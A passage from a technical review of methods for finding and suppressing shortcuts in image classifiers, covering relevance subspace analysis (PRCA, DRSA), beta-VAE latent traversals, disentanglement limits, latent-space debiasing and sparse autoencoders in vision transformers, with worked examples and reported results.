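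PRCA also gave a partial defence against doctored explanations. An attacker can change an image imperceptibly so that the model's output stays nearly the same but the heatmap looks like that of an unrelated picture, which could hide a shortcut from an auditor. The researchers did this to 50 pictures of Tibetan terriers. The heatmap of the first PRCA component remained closer to the original heatmap than to the fake one. Adding more components made the fake heatmap reappear, so the defence works only if the auditor looks at very few components.

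Chormai, Hashemi and colleagues (2026), in *Distilling Lightweight Domain Experts from Large ML Models by Identifying Relevant Subspaces*, use PRCA to compress models. They train a small "student" network to copy only those parts of a large "teacher" that matter for a few classes. The student would presumably copy the teacher's shortcuts too. They changed PRCA to maximise the margin between the predicted class and the runner-up instead of the score for one class. An auditor might want the same change, since evidence that supports "carton" and "crate" equally does not explain why the model chose "carton". They also added terms that favour directions with large activations or large responses, to make the result more stable. They report that the students are more accurate than those of existing layer-by-layer methods and match the teacher's heatmaps more closely.

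### Dividing a layer into several concepts

PRCA ranks directions by relevance but isn't designed to give each one a separate meaning, so a ruler and a ragged border could both load on the first component. Disentangled relevant subspace analysis (DRSA) divides the whole layer into K subspaces, with the aim of making each one relevant in different images.

It starts from the positive part of the relevance of subspace *k* in image *n*, written R⁺_kn, which is R_k if that is positive and 0 otherwise. DRSA then looks for the orthogonal matrix U that maximises

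M^0.5_k M^2_n [R⁺_kn]

The generalised mean M^p raises values to the power *p*, averages them, and raises the result to the power 1/*p*. The inner mean pools over images with *p* = 2, which gives large values extra weight, so a subspace scores higher if its relevance is concentrated in a few images. Those images can later serve as its prototypes. The outer mean pools over subspaces with *p* = 0.5, which penalises imbalance and stops one subspace from taking all the relevance.

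Suppose there are two images, each with a total relevance of 2, and two subspaces.

| Division of relevance | Subspace 1 (images 1, 2) | Subspace 2 (images 1, 2) | Pooled over images | Objective |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shared equally | 1, 1 | 1, 1 | 1 and 1 | 1 |
| One subspace takes all | 2, 2 | 0, 0 | 2 and 0 | 0.5 |
| One subspace per image | 2, 0 | 0, 2 | 1.41 and 1.41 | 1.41 |

The last division is the best, and it is also the one an auditor would want if image 1 shows a ruler and image 2 shows a ragged border.

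Unlike PRCA's optimization problem, DRSA's has no closed-form solution. DRSA starts from a random orthogonal matrix and alternates between a gradient step that increases the objective and a correction that makes the matrix orthogonal again, U ← U(UᵀU)^(−1/2). For each class, Chormai's team sampled 20 random positions in each of 500 training images, which gave 10,000 pairs of activation and response vectors. They ran 5,000 iterations from each of three random starts and kept the result with the highest objective. This took about 10 minutes for a layer with 512 channels and an hour for one with 1,536. Different starts can lead to different subspaces, so a careful auditor would check whether a suspicious component reappears in another run.

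After DRSA finds the subspaces, a person looks at their heatmaps on a few prototype images to decide what each subspace represents. To choose these images, the team drew 1,000 random sets from the class and took the set with the highest DRSA objective. DRSA doesn't require concept labels, but a subspace may not match a concept that a person can name.

Ignoring negative relevance can also produce components where none exist. *Decomposing Representation Space into Interpretable Subspaces with Unsupervised Learning* (2025) describes a similar illusion in experiments that edit activations. For example, activations might vary along one axis that has no effect on the output, while a second axis would affect the output but is always zero on normal data. The model doesn't use the plane formed by these axes, but an edit along the diagonal still changes the output because it moves the second coordinate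 away from zero.

With gradients as the response, DRSA can run into the same problem. For example, two images could have activations of (2, 0) and (−2, 0), with **c** = (0, 1) for both. On the original axes, every relevance is zero, and so is the objective. If the axes are rotated by 45 degrees, one component has a relevance of 1 in the first image and −1 in the second, and the other has −1 and 1. DRSA discards the negative values, which makes the objective 0.71, so the rotated axes score higher. The two components cancel in each image, and an auditor can see this by keeping the negative values and adding the components.

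### Tests that remove parts of the image

Chormai and colleagues evaluated both methods by patch-flipping, which divides the image into patches of 16×16 pixels, removes them from most to least relevant, and fills the gaps from the surrounding pixels. If the heatmap shows what the model relies on, the class score should fall quickly, so a smaller area under the score curve is better. They tested three networks on 50 ImageNet classes and a fourth on seven classes from Places365, a collection of scene photographs.

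To test PRCA, the researchers kept a single direction, computed its heatmap and removed patches in order of relevance. On VGG16 with LRP, the area (lower is better) was 5.36 for PRCA, 7.67 for the most relevant single channel, 7.92 for the first PCA direction and 9.28 for a random direction. PRCA also beat the other three in every one of the six combinations of network and attribution method. On VGG16 with LRP, it even beat the complete heatmap, which scored 5.97. The researchers suggest that the complete heatmap contains negative evidence that masks some of the relevant features. In four of the six combinations, however, the complete heatmap did better than PRCA.

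Each of the four DRSA components had its own order for removing patches, and at every step the team removed the next patches in all four orders. If the components highlight different parts of the object, this destroys all the evidence sooner. The team compared DRSA with random subspaces, subspaces based on human concept labels, and a version of DRSA that uses the activations but not the model's response. The table shows the results with LRP.

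| Division into components | VGG16 | NFNet-F0 | ResNet18 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 5.97 | 3.75 | 3.60 |
| Random subspaces | 4.07 | 3.39 | 3.23 |
| Labelled concepts | 3.36 | not tested | 2.57 |
| DRSA with activations only | 3.20 | 1.96 | 2.40 |
| DRSA | 2.81 | 1.96 | 2.16 |

Even random subspaces lowered the area on VGG16 by almost 2, so much of the improvement over the undivided heatmap comes simply from dividing it. The last two rows give a fairer comparison. Taking the model's response into account helped on VGG16 and ResNet18 but made no difference on NFNet-F0, the most accurate of the ImageNet models.

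This test rewards components that lie in different places, and so does a second measure in the same paper, called separability:

separability = E[Σ_p max_k R_pk − max_k Σ_p R_pk]

Suppose there are two pixels and two concepts, and each concept has a relevance of 5. If each concept has all its relevance on a different pixel, the first term is 5 + 5 = 10 and the second is 5, so separability is 5. If both concepts split their relevance equally between the two pixels, both terms are 5 and separability is 0. On VGG16, DRSA scored 7.24, the version that uses only activations scored 5.03, and random subspaces scored 2.16.

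Chormai's team justifies the measure by noting that visual patterns in these networks usually occupy separate parts of the image, as a ball and a basketball player's face do. But the colour and shape of a woodpecker's eye overlap, as do a ruler's tick marks and its straight edge, and an ordinary heatmap is least informative in these cases. A method that separated such properties perfectly would not score any higher for doing so. The patch-flipping results are good evidence that DRSA separates objects and regions, but they don't show how well it separates properties that share the same pixels.

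### The carton watermark

The most direct test of DRSA as a shortcut detector was whether it would recover a known shortcut in ImageNet's "carton" class. Many of the class's training images have a watermark in Chinese characters across the middle, and Anders and colleagues had already used SpRAy to show that VGG16 relies on it. Many also have a web address or a date in the bottom right corner, but the usual cropping removes it before the image reaches the network.

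The team divided a middle layer of VGG16 into four subspaces. In the heatmaps, only one of them, S4, highlighted the watermark prominently. To measure how well S4 identifies watermarked images, the researchers hand-labelled 100 further carton images, 42 of which had the watermark. Ranking the images by the relevance of S4 gave an AUC of 0.909, compared with 0.842 for SpRAy's best cluster.

The comparison has limits. Chormai and colleagues replaced SpRAy's spectral clustering with k-means, a simpler method that assigns each heatmap to the nearest of four cluster centres, and ranked images by their distance to a centre. With 100 images, each AUC has a standard error of roughly 0.03 to 0.04, so the true difference could easily be smaller than the measured one. On the other hand, the watermark's fixed position suits SpRAy, which compares heatmaps cell by cell. The team expects DRSA to have a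 larger advantage when an artefact's position varies, as a ruler's does, but this experiment could not test this.

The researchers then tried to repair the model by subtracting the shortcut's relevance from its score for "carton":

f_refined(**x**) = f(**x**) − R_S4(**x**)

This was too crude, because S4 also contained legitimate evidence, much of it negative. They therefore subtracted only the excess over the average for carton training images, max(0, R_S4 − E[R_S4]). If the average is 2, a picture with a relevance of 5 in S4 loses 3 points, and one with a relevance of 1 loses nothing. This preserves ordinary evidence in S4 but probably also leaves some of the shortcut in place, since the average includes watermarked cartons.

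To test the repair, the team used the validation images of "carton" and four classes that VGG16 often confuses with it: crate, envelope, packet and safe. They pasted a half-transparent watermark onto 25% of the images in those four classes. Accuracy fell from about 82% to 76%, which confirms that the watermark influences the model. Subtracting the excess relevance of S4 recovered 3.6 percentage points of accuracy. On images without added watermarks, the repaired model did as well as the original.

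Retraining the network's last layer on images with added watermarks recovered 4.8 points. ImageNet has 50 validation images per class, so the test set contained 250 images, and the gains amount to 12 images for retraining and 9 for subtraction. A difference of three images is weak evidence about which repair is better. The repairs differ more in what they require. For retraining, somebody has to extract the watermark, paste it onto other images and decide how many to alter. Subtraction requires only the four subspaces and a person who recognises the bad one, so it may be the only option if the artefact is hard to cut out or imitate.

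### Choosing the layer and the number of subspaces

An auditor has to choose a layer and a number of subspaces before running DRSA, and neither choice has a correct answer. The layer affects what kind of concept the auditor is likely to find. Chormai's team matched the channels of two VGG16 layers to a collection of labelled concepts. In the middle layer used for the carton experiment, the channels matched 22 textures, 10 objects and 1 scene; in the last convolutional layer, 24 textures, 31 objects and 11 scenes. A fine pattern used as a shortcut, such as tick marks, may therefore be easier to isolate in a middle layer, and a whole background may be easier to find near the end of the network.

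DRSA assigns every direction in the layer to a subspace, so dividing 512 channels into four subspaces gives each one 128 dimensions. A watermark probably needs fewer, which may be why S4 also held legitimate evidence. Using more subspaces would make each one narrower, but it could also split the watermark among several and would give the auditor more heatmaps to inspect. The team tried 2, 4, 8 and 16 subspaces and three different layers. DRSA mostly did better than the version that used only activations, so its advantage doesn't depend on one particular setting, but the comparison doesn't show which setting is best for finding a shortcut.

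The auditor also has to decide which images to analyse together. In another experiment, the team fitted eight subspaces to six butterfly classes at once. They counted a subspace as typical of a class if the 75th percentile of its relevance within that class was higher than the 85th percentile across all the butterflies. Ten pairs of subspace and class met this criterion. One subspace, which responded to white dots, was typical of both monarchs and admirals. The same procedure could show that several classes share a watermark, which an analysis of one class at a time would miss.

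## Inspecting the latent dimensions of a dataset

An auditor can also look for shortcuts in a dataset before anyone trains a classifier on it. One way is to compress every image into a few numbers and check which of these differ between the classes. *Shortcut Detection with Variational Autoencoders* (Müller, Roschmann and colleagues, 2023) does this with a beta-VAE, a version of the variational autoencoder. The method can find shortcuts that have no particular location in the image, such as the camera's zoom.

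### How a beta-VAE compresses images

A variational autoencoder (VAE) consists of two networks, an encoder and a decoder. The encoder describes an image by a short list of latent dimensions, 10 or 32 in this study. For each dimension *j*, it outputs a mean μ_j and a standard deviation σ_j. The VAE then samples a value z_j from the normal distribution with that mean and standard deviation, and the decoder is trained to reconstruct the image from the sampled values. Training uses no class labels, and nobody specifies what a dimension should represent.

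The loss has two terms:

loss = reconstruction error + β · Σ_j ½(μ_j² + σ_j² − 1 − ln σ_j²)

The sum is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which measures how far the encoder's distributions are from a standard normal distribution. A dimension with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1 for every image adds nothing to the divergence, but it gives the decoder only noise. If a dimension has a mean of 2 and a standard deviation of 0.5 for an image, it adds ½(4 + 0.25 − 1 + 1.39) = 2.32. The VAE therefore uses a dimension only when it improves the reconstruction enough to outweigh this penalty. An ordinary VAE has β = 1, and a beta-VAE usually has a larger value.

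A larger β also pushes the dimensions towards independence. Klein, Carvalho and colleagues (2023), in *Improving Explainability of Disentangled Representations using Multipath-Attribution Mappings*, use an earlier result that splits the average KL term into three parts:

average KL = I(x; z) + TC(z) + Σ_j KL(q(z_j) ‖ p(z_j))

I(x; z) is the mutual information, which measures how much the latent values reveal about the image. TC(z) is the total correlation, which is zero only if the dimensions are independent. If two dimensions both encoded the presence of a ruler, one would predict the other, and the total correlation would be positive. The VAE can avoid this penalty by representing the ruler in a single dimension. The last term measures how far the overall distribution of each dimension, q(z_j), is from the standard normal p(z_j).

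However, a larger β also penalises the mutual information, so the decoder receives less detail and its images become blurrier. Klein's team used a variant that puts the extra weight only on the total correlation.

Müller's team chose the settings separately for each dataset. They started with 32 dimensions and β = 1, and removed dimensions if some varied much less than a standard normal distribution would. They then raised β as far as they could while every dimension still carried information. The final values of β ranged from 1.25 for audio recordings to 10 for photographs of faces.

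### Ranking the dimensions and decoding them

With a trained beta-VAE, the procedure is as follows:

1. Encode every image and record the mean of each dimension.
2. Rank the dimensions by how strongly they are related to the class labels.
3. For each of the top dimensions, change its value step by step, keep the others fixed, and decode the results.
4. Have a person decide what changes in the decoded images, and whether that property belongs to the task.

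Müller and colleagues rank the dimensions in two ways. One uses the Wasserstein distance, which is the average distance the values of one class must move to match those of another. For two samples of equal size, this means sorting both, pairing their values in order and averaging the absolute differences.

| | Class A | Class B | Differences | Distance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dimension 1 | 0, 1, 2 | 3, 4, 5 | 3, 3, 3 | 3 |
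| Dimension 2 | 0, 1, 2 | 0.5, 1, 1.5 | 0.5, 0, 0.5 | 1/3 |

Dimension 1 separates the classes completely and ranks higher than dimension 2. In dimension 2, both classes have an average of 1, but the Wasserstein distance between them is still above zero because class A is more spread out. If there are more than two classes, the method computes the distance for every pair and keeps the largest, called the maximum pairwise Wasserstein distance.

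The team computes the other ranking by freezing the encoder, training a linear classifier on the latent means, and summing each dimension's absolute weights. The two rankings have opposite weaknesses. Doubling all values of a dimension would double its Wasserstein distance but halve the weight a classifier needs to use it. A dimension that ranks high in both is therefore a safer candidate than one that ranks high in only one.

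Step 3 is a latent traversal. The auditor takes one image, varies a single latent dimension from the lowest to the highest value found in the dataset, and looks at the decoded pictures. Since these pictures may be blurry or misleading, the team also looks at the real images with the most extreme values in that dimension.

### What the method found in six datasets

In all six datasets that Müller's team tested, the dimension that represented the shortcut was among the top three on both rankings.

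| Dataset | Task | Shortcut | Rank by distance | Rank by weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lemon Quality | Good, bad or no lemon | Zoom level | 1 of 10 | 2 of 10 |
| COVID-19 | COVID-19 in chest X-rays | Patient's position | 1 of 32 | 2 of 32 |
| ASVspoof | Genuine or fake speech | Silence at the start | 2 of 32 | 2 of 32 |
| CelebA | Hair colour | Gender | 3 of 32 | 3 of 32 |
| Colored MNIST | Handwritten digits | Colour | 1 of 32 | 1 of 32 |
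| Waterbirds | Water bird or land bird | Background | 2 of 32 | 3 of 32 |

The lemon dataset provides the best evidence that the method can find something new, because the team believes nobody had reported its shortcut before, which is the lemon's size in the picture. The dataset has 2,533 photographs for training quality-control systems. When the researchers varied the top dimension, the lemon grew or shrank in the frame. The real photographs at the two extremes confirmed this, with mostly bad lemons in close-up at one end and good lemons at a distance at the other. A classifier could therefore rely partly on size to judge whether a lemon is good or bad.

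The COVID-19 dataset combines 112,528 X-rays from two sources, one with only positive cases and the other with only negative ones. In the traversal, positive patients appeared closer to the scanner than negative ones, whose images showed black background above and below the chest. This difference in position is suspicious, but the appearance of the lungs changed along the same dimension, so a high rank for this dimension does not show how much of the class difference comes from position and how much from the lungs.

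For the audio data, the researchers converted 6,380 recordings into spectrograms, which are images of the frequencies present at each moment. Varying one latent dimension lengthened or shortened the opening silence. Genuine recordings, unlike fake ones, tended to start with silence. Earlier research had found that fake-speech detectors exploited this difference, so the audio data tested whether the method would recover a known shortcut outside ordinary photographs.

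CelebA contains 202,599 photographs of celebrities, and blond hair is more common among the women. A traversal of dimension 26 made the faces look more male or more female. For comparison, the team trained a standard image classifier to predict hair colour and computed heatmaps for its most important features. The heatmaps highlighted the hair, forehead and eyes, but none made the gender shortcut obvious. The comparison is not entirely fair to heatmaps, because they explain one classifier, which may have relied on gender only a little, while the traversal describes the dataset.

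The team concludes that a person only has to review the top three dimensions. But all six datasets contained a shortcut, and they knew five of the six shortcuts in advance. The results therefore don't show how often a person would flag a harmless dimension in a dataset without a shortcut.

### A correlation in the data

The method's main limit is that it finds a correlation in the data but does not show that a given classifier uses it. In the invented hospital, a "ruler" dimension would rank high even if the hospital had cropped the rulers out before training its classifier. The linear classifier used for the second ranking can't show what the hospital's classifier uses either, because it is a new model that the auditor trains on the latent means.

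The method can also miss a shortcut that a classifier uses. A VAE learns to reconstruct images, and a small mark contributes little to the reconstruction error, however well it predicts the label. Müller's team worked with images of 128×128 pixels, a size at which a ruler's tick marks might disappear. Klein and colleagues warn that shrinking images can remove local features, and that a small latent space cannot hold all the detail of large images. The method is therefore better at finding shortcuts such as a visible zoom level or background than a faint watermark.

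### Linking the dimensions to predictions

Klein and colleagues, who presented their method at a medical-imaging conference in 2022, go a step further by building the classifier on top of the latent dimensions. The encoder reduces an image to 10 dimensions, and a small network predicts the diagnosis from these alone. An expert can then compare three attributions:

- from the image to the prediction, which is an ordinary heatmap;
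- from the latent dimensions to the prediction, which shows how much each dimension counted for or against each class;
- from the image to a latent dimension, which shows the pixels that determine its value.

The third one helps to check the expert's interpretation of a traversal. For example, if the expert thinks a dimension represents the thickness of a handwritten digit, that dimension's heatmap should highlight the strokes.

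The team computes the attributions in two ways. Expected gradients average the model's gradients along paths from many other images in the dataset to the one being examined. For occlusion maps, the team covers one patch of the image at a time and records how the output changes.

In a test with coloured digits, each of three digits had a fixed hue in the training data. A single latent dimension captured both the digit and the hue, and the classifier used almost nothing else. When the researchers weakened the link between digit and hue in part of the training data, the encoder also represented other features, and the classifier used them.

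In a more realistic example, many retina scans had trimmed edges that could identify the patient and so serve as a shortcut. For one healthy patient, the expected-gradients heatmap highlighted the top and bottom of the scan, which suggested that the classifier used these trim marks. But the trim marks appeared mainly in latent dimension 5, and the prediction depended mostly on dimensions 2 and 3, which controlled the brightness of the outer retinal layer and the curvature of the retina. Klein's team concluded that the classifier did not use the trim marks, and that cropping the scans because of the heatmap could have done harm.

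That conclusion is somewhat uncertain because the trim marks were also present, less clearly, in dimension 1, together with many other features. Adding or removing trim marks, as Winkler's group did with scale bars, would test it more directly.

In a third case, the classifier misclassified a harmless mole as a melanoma, and its heatmap was spread almost evenly over the photograph. According to the latent attribution, skin brightness and mole size contributed most to the error. Since size can be legitimate evidence, the attribution cannot show whether the classifier used a valid feature incorrectly or relied on a shortcut, so an expert has to decide.

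This approach explains only classifiers built on such an encoder, and compressing an image into 10 numbers can lower their accuracy. A hospital that already has a classifier would need a method that works on that model's own activations, such as a sparse autoencoder. *DISSECT* (Ghandeharioun et al., 2022) instead trains a model to generate traversals tied to a classifier's decisions.

### Why a dimension may not match a concept

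Ideally, each dimension in all of these methods would represent one property, which researchers call disentanglement. *Challenging Common Assumptions in the Unsupervised Learning of Disentangled Representations* (Locatello, Bauer and colleagues, 2018) proves that unlabelled data cannot guarantee this without inductive biases, which are assumptions about both the model and the data that favour some solutions over others.

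A small example shows the problem. Suppose *a* represents the presence of a ruler and *b* the size of the lesion, and both are independent with a standard normal distribution. Now define two new dimensions:

c = (a + b)/√2

d = (a − b)/√2

The mixed dimensions *c* and *d* are also independent with a standard normal distribution. A decoder that first converts *c* and *d* back into *a* and *b* produces exactly the same images. Neither the data nor a requirement that the dimensions be independent therefore gives a reason to prefer the useful pair to the mixed one. DRSA involves a similar choice of axes inside a classifier, but it can use the model's response to guide it.

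Locatello's team also ran a large set of experiments, in which the training methods produced the statistical properties that their losses encouraged. But the team found no apparent way to identify the well-disentangled models without labels. *A Sober Look at the Unsupervised Learning of Disentangled Representations* (2020), an extended version of the work, adds that different measures of disentanglement don't always agree.

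Müller and colleagues reply that their method does not rely on the VAE alone, because a person checks whether each dimension matches a real-world concept. They add that it can work even when a dimension mixes two concepts, as in the COVID-19 data. This is a reasonable answer for the dimensions that the person sees, but it does not help if a shortcut is spread over so many dimensions that none reaches the top of the ranking. For example, if two classes differ by 3 units along a "ruler" axis and the representation spreads this axis evenly over nine dimensions, the classes differ by only 1 unit in each (3/√9), and some other property could outrank all nine.

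Shortcuts also make disentanglement harder. A beta-VAE favours independent dimensions, but a shortcut and the real feature both correlate with the label, so they usually correlate with each other. Combining them in one dimension can then give a lower loss than separating them, as happened with the coloured digits that Klein's team used.

### Suppressing the shortcut in the latent space

Several researchers have tried to use separated dimensions to train classifiers that ignore a shortcut. These experiments also test whether the separation works, since a classifier should do better on changed data if the right dimensions have lost their influence. (Correcting a model that is already trained raises further questions, which a later section covers.)

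*Chroma-VAE* (Yang, Kirichenko and colleagues, 2022) divides the latent space into two parts. The decoder uses both parts to rebuild the image, but a classifier trained at the same time uses only the smaller one. Because shortcuts are often simple and predictive, training the classifier tends to concentrate them in the smaller part. The team then discards this classifier and trains a new one on the larger part.

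Yang's team tested this on digits whose colour matched the label in 90% of the training images and 10% of the test images. The digit matched the label only 75% of the time, so 75% was the best score possible without using colour. An ordinary classifier scored 17.8% on the test images, and the new classifier scored 72.4%. The new classifier's accuracy dropped to 62.8% when the team raised β from 1 to 10, and to 49.4% when they raised it to 100. The team suggests that colour and digit could not become independent because both were related to the label.

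On chest X-rays from two sources, Chroma-VAE raised worst-group accuracy (accuracy on the combination of class and shortcut that the model handles worst) from 10.3% to 57.8%. But average accuracy fell from 85.0% to 59.9%, and the researchers think the VAE missed some useful features of the X-rays.

Müller and colleagues object that Chroma-VAE discards whatever is easiest to learn, when a person should decide which features are shortcuts. Pal, Varshney and Rai (2025) found in *Shortcut Invariance* that Chroma-VAE's robustness largely disappears if the final classifier is a logistic regression or a small neural network instead of a nearest-neighbour method. They think the second part of the latent space still contains the shortcut on a smaller scale, and a classifier with adjustable weights can enlarge it again.

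Their own method keeps all the dimensions and makes the classifier less sensitive to some of them. For each dimension *j*, it computes v_j, the absolute correlation between the latent mean and the label. During training, it adds random noise in proportion to v_j:

z̄_j = z_j + α v_j e_j

Here e_j is standard normal noise and α sets its overall strength. The classifier has to predict the correct label from the noisy values and give nearly the same output as it does without noise. For small α, the average squared change in an output *f* is approximately

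α² Σ_j v_j² (∂f/∂z_j)²

The derivatives form the Jacobian, so this is a type of Jacobian regularisation, which penalises a model when small changes in its inputs cause large changes in its output. In the coloured digits, the colour dimension had a correlation of about 0.72, so the penalty on the same sensitivity is about 52 times as high as for a dimension with a correlation of 0.1.

The table shows worst-group accuracy in per cent after training on data with no counterexamples. For instance, every blond person in the training data was a woman, and every water bird was on water.

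| Task and shortcut | Ordinary training | Chroma-VAE | Pal and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Blond hair, gender | 27.5 | 54.4 | 58.9 |
| Attractiveness, smiling | 15.3 | 53.1 | 61.0 |
| Bird type, background | 23.9 | 11.2 | 31.0 |

Both methods did much better with faces than with birds, probably because a whole background contains too much information to fit neatly into a few dimensions. With features from a pretrained network and a training set that included some counterexamples, Pal's method reached 87.3% on the birds, compared with 72.6% for ordinary training. For these experiments, the team chose models by their worst-group accuracy on validation data, which requires labels for the shortcut. On tissue slides from hospitals that were not in the training data, the score rose only from 81.6% to 83.3%, with a standard deviation of 2.1 points between runs.

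The method assumes that shortcuts correlate with the label more strongly than legitimate features do. The coloured digits were designed that way, but other datasets may not fit the assumption. If a ragged border in the invented hospital correlated with malignancy at 0.8, and the ruler at 0.66, the method would penalise sensitivity to the border about 1.5 times as much as sensitivity to the ruler. A good diagnostic feature should correlate with the diagnosis, so treating every dimension that does so as a shortcut can suppress the evidence that doctors want the model to use.

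Pal's team measured part of this loss of accuracy. When they made colour unrelated to the label, so that there was no shortcut to remove, their method's accuracy on data from the same source was 68.8%, compared with 74.4% for ordinary training. They describe the loss as modest, but it could be larger in a task where one legitimate feature accounts for most of the correct predictions, because that feature would receive most of the noise. Müller's team avoids this by treating correlation as a necessary but not sufficient sign of a shortcut and having a person decide whether it is one.

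If the shortcut is already known and labelled, researchers can separate it without guessing from correlations. *Mitigating Shortcut Learning via Feature Disentanglement in Medical Imaging* (Müller and Berens, 2026; a different Müller) benchmarks several ways of doing this. The networks reduce each image to four numbers, two for the diagnosis and two for the shortcut, and most of the methods penalise statistical dependence between the two pairs. The paper also tests rebalancing, which repeats rare combinations of diagnosis and shortcut during training.

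The experiments used digits with line thickness as the shortcut, chest X-rays of fluid around the lungs with the patient's sex as the shortcut, and retina scans with an artificial image filter as the shortcut. In training, diagnosis and shortcut agreed in 95% of cases, and in the hardest test they disagreed in 95%. The first three columns of results show the AUC on that test, in per cent. The last column shows how accurately a simple classifier could predict the patient's sex from the two numbers meant for the diagnosis, where 50% means no information about sex remains.

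| Method | Digits | Chest X-rays | Retina scans | Sex read from diagnosis numbers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 88 | 46 | 74 | 85 |
| Rebalancing | 97 | 84 | 90 | 67 |
| Distance correlation | 92 | 49 | 88 | 76 |
| Distance correlation and rebalancing | 98 | 85 | 98 | 54 |
| Mutual information | 98 | 85 | 97 | 52 |

The networks learned to reduce two measures of dependence, distance correlation and mutual information. On the X-rays, reducing distance correlation alone barely helped, while rebalancing alone did about as well as the best methods. But after rebalancing, the diagnosis numbers still contained information about sex, so an audit that only probes the latent space could judge such a model too harshly. Reducing mutual information worked without rebalancing but took 52 minutes on the X-rays, compared with 3 minutes for distance correlation with rebalancing.

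The benefit also depended on the shortcut's strength. For the digits, no method improved much on ordinary training unless diagnosis and shortcut agreed in more than 85% of the training cases. Müller and Berens tested only one known shortcut at a time and caution that a model may switch to another when it can no longer use the first.

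## Finding concepts inside vision transformers and multimodal models

Concepts are harder to find in the activations of newer types of model. A vision transformer cuts an image into patches and turns each patch into a vector. In every layer, attention exchanges information between the patches, and then a small network, the multilayer perceptron (MLP), processes each patch separately. Large multimodal models connect such an image encoder to a language model, so they can answer questions about pictures. In *Mechanistic understanding and validation of large AI models with SemanticLens*, Dreyer, Berend and colleagues (2025) found that the units of vision transformers are harder to interpret than those of ResNets, a common family of convolutional networks.

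### Why one unit responds to several things

Many units are polysemantic, meaning they respond to several unrelated things. *Toy Models of Superposition* (2022) explains this by showing that a network can store more features than it has units if the features' directions overlap.

For example, a layer with two units could store three features of a skin photograph:

| Feature | First unit | Second unit |
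|---|---|---|
| Ruler | 1 | 0 |
| Ink mark | −0.5 | 0.87 |
| Hair | −0.5 | −0.87 |

Both units respond to ink marks and to hair, so neither can be named after a single feature. We can still recover the features. An ink mark of strength 2 produces the activations (−1, 1.73). Taking the dot product of these activations with each of the three feature directions gives −1 for the ruler, 2 for the ink mark and −1 for hair, which recovers the ink mark at its correct strength. But if a ruler and an ink mark, each of strength 1, appear together, both get a value of only 0.5 because their directions interfere.

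Sharing units works best when few features are active at once. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a text on the theory of deep learning, points out that most potential collisions between features then never happen, so rare features are the natural candidates for sharing. A watermark in a few dozen images might therefore be harder to find among the units than a ruler that appears in a quarter of the images.

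### How a sparse autoencoder separates the features

A sparse autoencoder (SAE) tries to recover the feature directions from the activations alone. Gao, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders*, use a version that limits the number of active features directly:

**z** = TopK(W_enc(**a** − **b**))

**â** = W_dec **z** + **b**

loss = ‖**a** − **â**‖²

The encoder W_enc turns the activations **a** into a long list of feature strengths. TopK keeps the *k* largest strengths and sets the others to zero, and the decoder W_dec reconstructs the activations from those *k* strengths. Each column of W_dec is the direction of one feature, and the columns form the dictionary. The vector **b** is a learned offset. Training minimises the squared reconstruction error.

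In the example above, suppose the dictionary contains the three directions, with *k* = 1 and **b** = 0. The encoder computes −1, 2 and −1 and keeps only the 2. The decoder then returns 2 × (−0.5, 0.87), which is the original (−1, 1.73) apart from rounding. Real dictionaries are much larger. *Co-Occurrence Priors Override Visual Spatial Evidence* (2026), a study of a vision-language model's false alarms about construction-site hazards, uses four times as many features as the layer has units, with 32 active at a time.

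Older SAEs keep all positive strengths and add to the loss a penalty on their sum. Gao's team notes that this penalty also shrinks the strengths of features that should be active. Many features can also "die" during training and never activate again. In the team's experiments, up to 90% of features died without countermeasures. The team reduced this to 7% in its largest SAE, which had 16 million features.

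A low reconstruction error does not guarantee a useful dictionary. With an unlimited number of features, an SAE could store a separate entry for every activation vector and reveal no structure. An SAE can also leave out information that the model's predictions depend on. When Gao's team replaced GPT-4's activations with reconstructions from their largest SAE, GPT-4's predictions became as poor as those of a model trained with about a tenth of the computing power. A model may therefore have a shortcut even if an auditor finds none in the dictionary.

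### How a feature gets a name

As with single channels, a person usually looks at the images that activate a feature most and then names it. Gao and colleagues warn that these names are often too broad. In a language model, one feature responded to the end of "don't stop" and "can't stop", but the explanation "stop" still scored well because it covered every case in which the feature was active. Similarly, an auditor might label a feature "ruler" when it responds to only one manufacturer's scale bar.

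Olson, Hinck and colleagues (2025), in *Probing the Representational Power of Sparse Autoencoders in Vision Models*, tested how closely SAE features match categories in an existing hierarchy. They trained SAEs on DINOv2, an image encoder that learns without labels. For each feature, they found the smallest category containing all the ImageNet classes that activated the feature, then measured its coverage, the fraction of the category's classes that activated it. Coverage was above 0.99 for 479 of 491,520 SAE features, 6 of 491,520 random directions, and none of the encoder's 61,440 original units. The SAEs clearly found real categories, such as whales and woodwind instruments, but only about one feature in a thousand matched a category this closely.

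SemanticLens, from Dreyer's team, automates the naming with CLIP, a model that matches images with captions. The team applied it to ordinary units, but it also works with SAE features. For each unit, it collects the images that activate the unit most (30 were enough in the ImageNet experiments), crops them to the relevant part and averages their CLIP representations. It then compares this average with two lists of written descriptions, one for valid concepts and one for spurious concepts. A unit that matches neither list counts as "unexpected", and a person should inspect it. The method can therefore reveal shortcuts the auditor did not list.

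In a ResNet trained on ImageNet, the units that unexpectedly contributed to the class "ox" included ones for palm trees, watermarks and Indian people. Carts also contributed. The team tested three of these concepts by generating pictures without an ox that contained an Indian person, a palm tree, a cart or all three. With only one of the three, the "ox" score still separated these pictures from real ox images almost perfectly, with an AUC above 0.98. With all three, the AUC fell to 0.91, and "ox" was among the model's top five predictions for more than half the pictures, so testing each shortcut separately would have understated the problem.

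The team also audited 26 other ImageNet classes and found that spurious or background concepts, such as snow for "shovel", were relevant in every one. In a melanoma classifier, SemanticLens found units for scale bars, blue plasters and reddened skin. Plasters and reddened skin counted strongly towards the non-melanoma class, while scale bars counted slightly more towards melanoma.

### Concept circuits

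Dreyer's team still had to write down which concepts were valid. In *"World Knowledge" in the Weights*, Chen, Li and Peng (2026) claim to flag spurious concepts in vision transformers without human annotation. They build a concept circuit, a graph whose nodes are concepts and whose edges show how strongly a concept in one layer influences a concept in a later one.

The nodes come from a cross-layer transcoder, a relative of the SAE. An SAE reconstructs the activations it receives, whereas the transcoder takes the inputs of the MLPs and predicts their outputs:

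**z**_l = φ(W_enc,l **x**_l)

**ŷ**_l = Σ_(m≤l) W_dec,m→l **z**_m

Here **x**_l is the input of the MLP in layer *l*, **ŷ**_l is its predicted output, and φ sets weak features to zero. The features in one layer can contribute to the outputs of all later layers, which makes it possible to connect features across layers.

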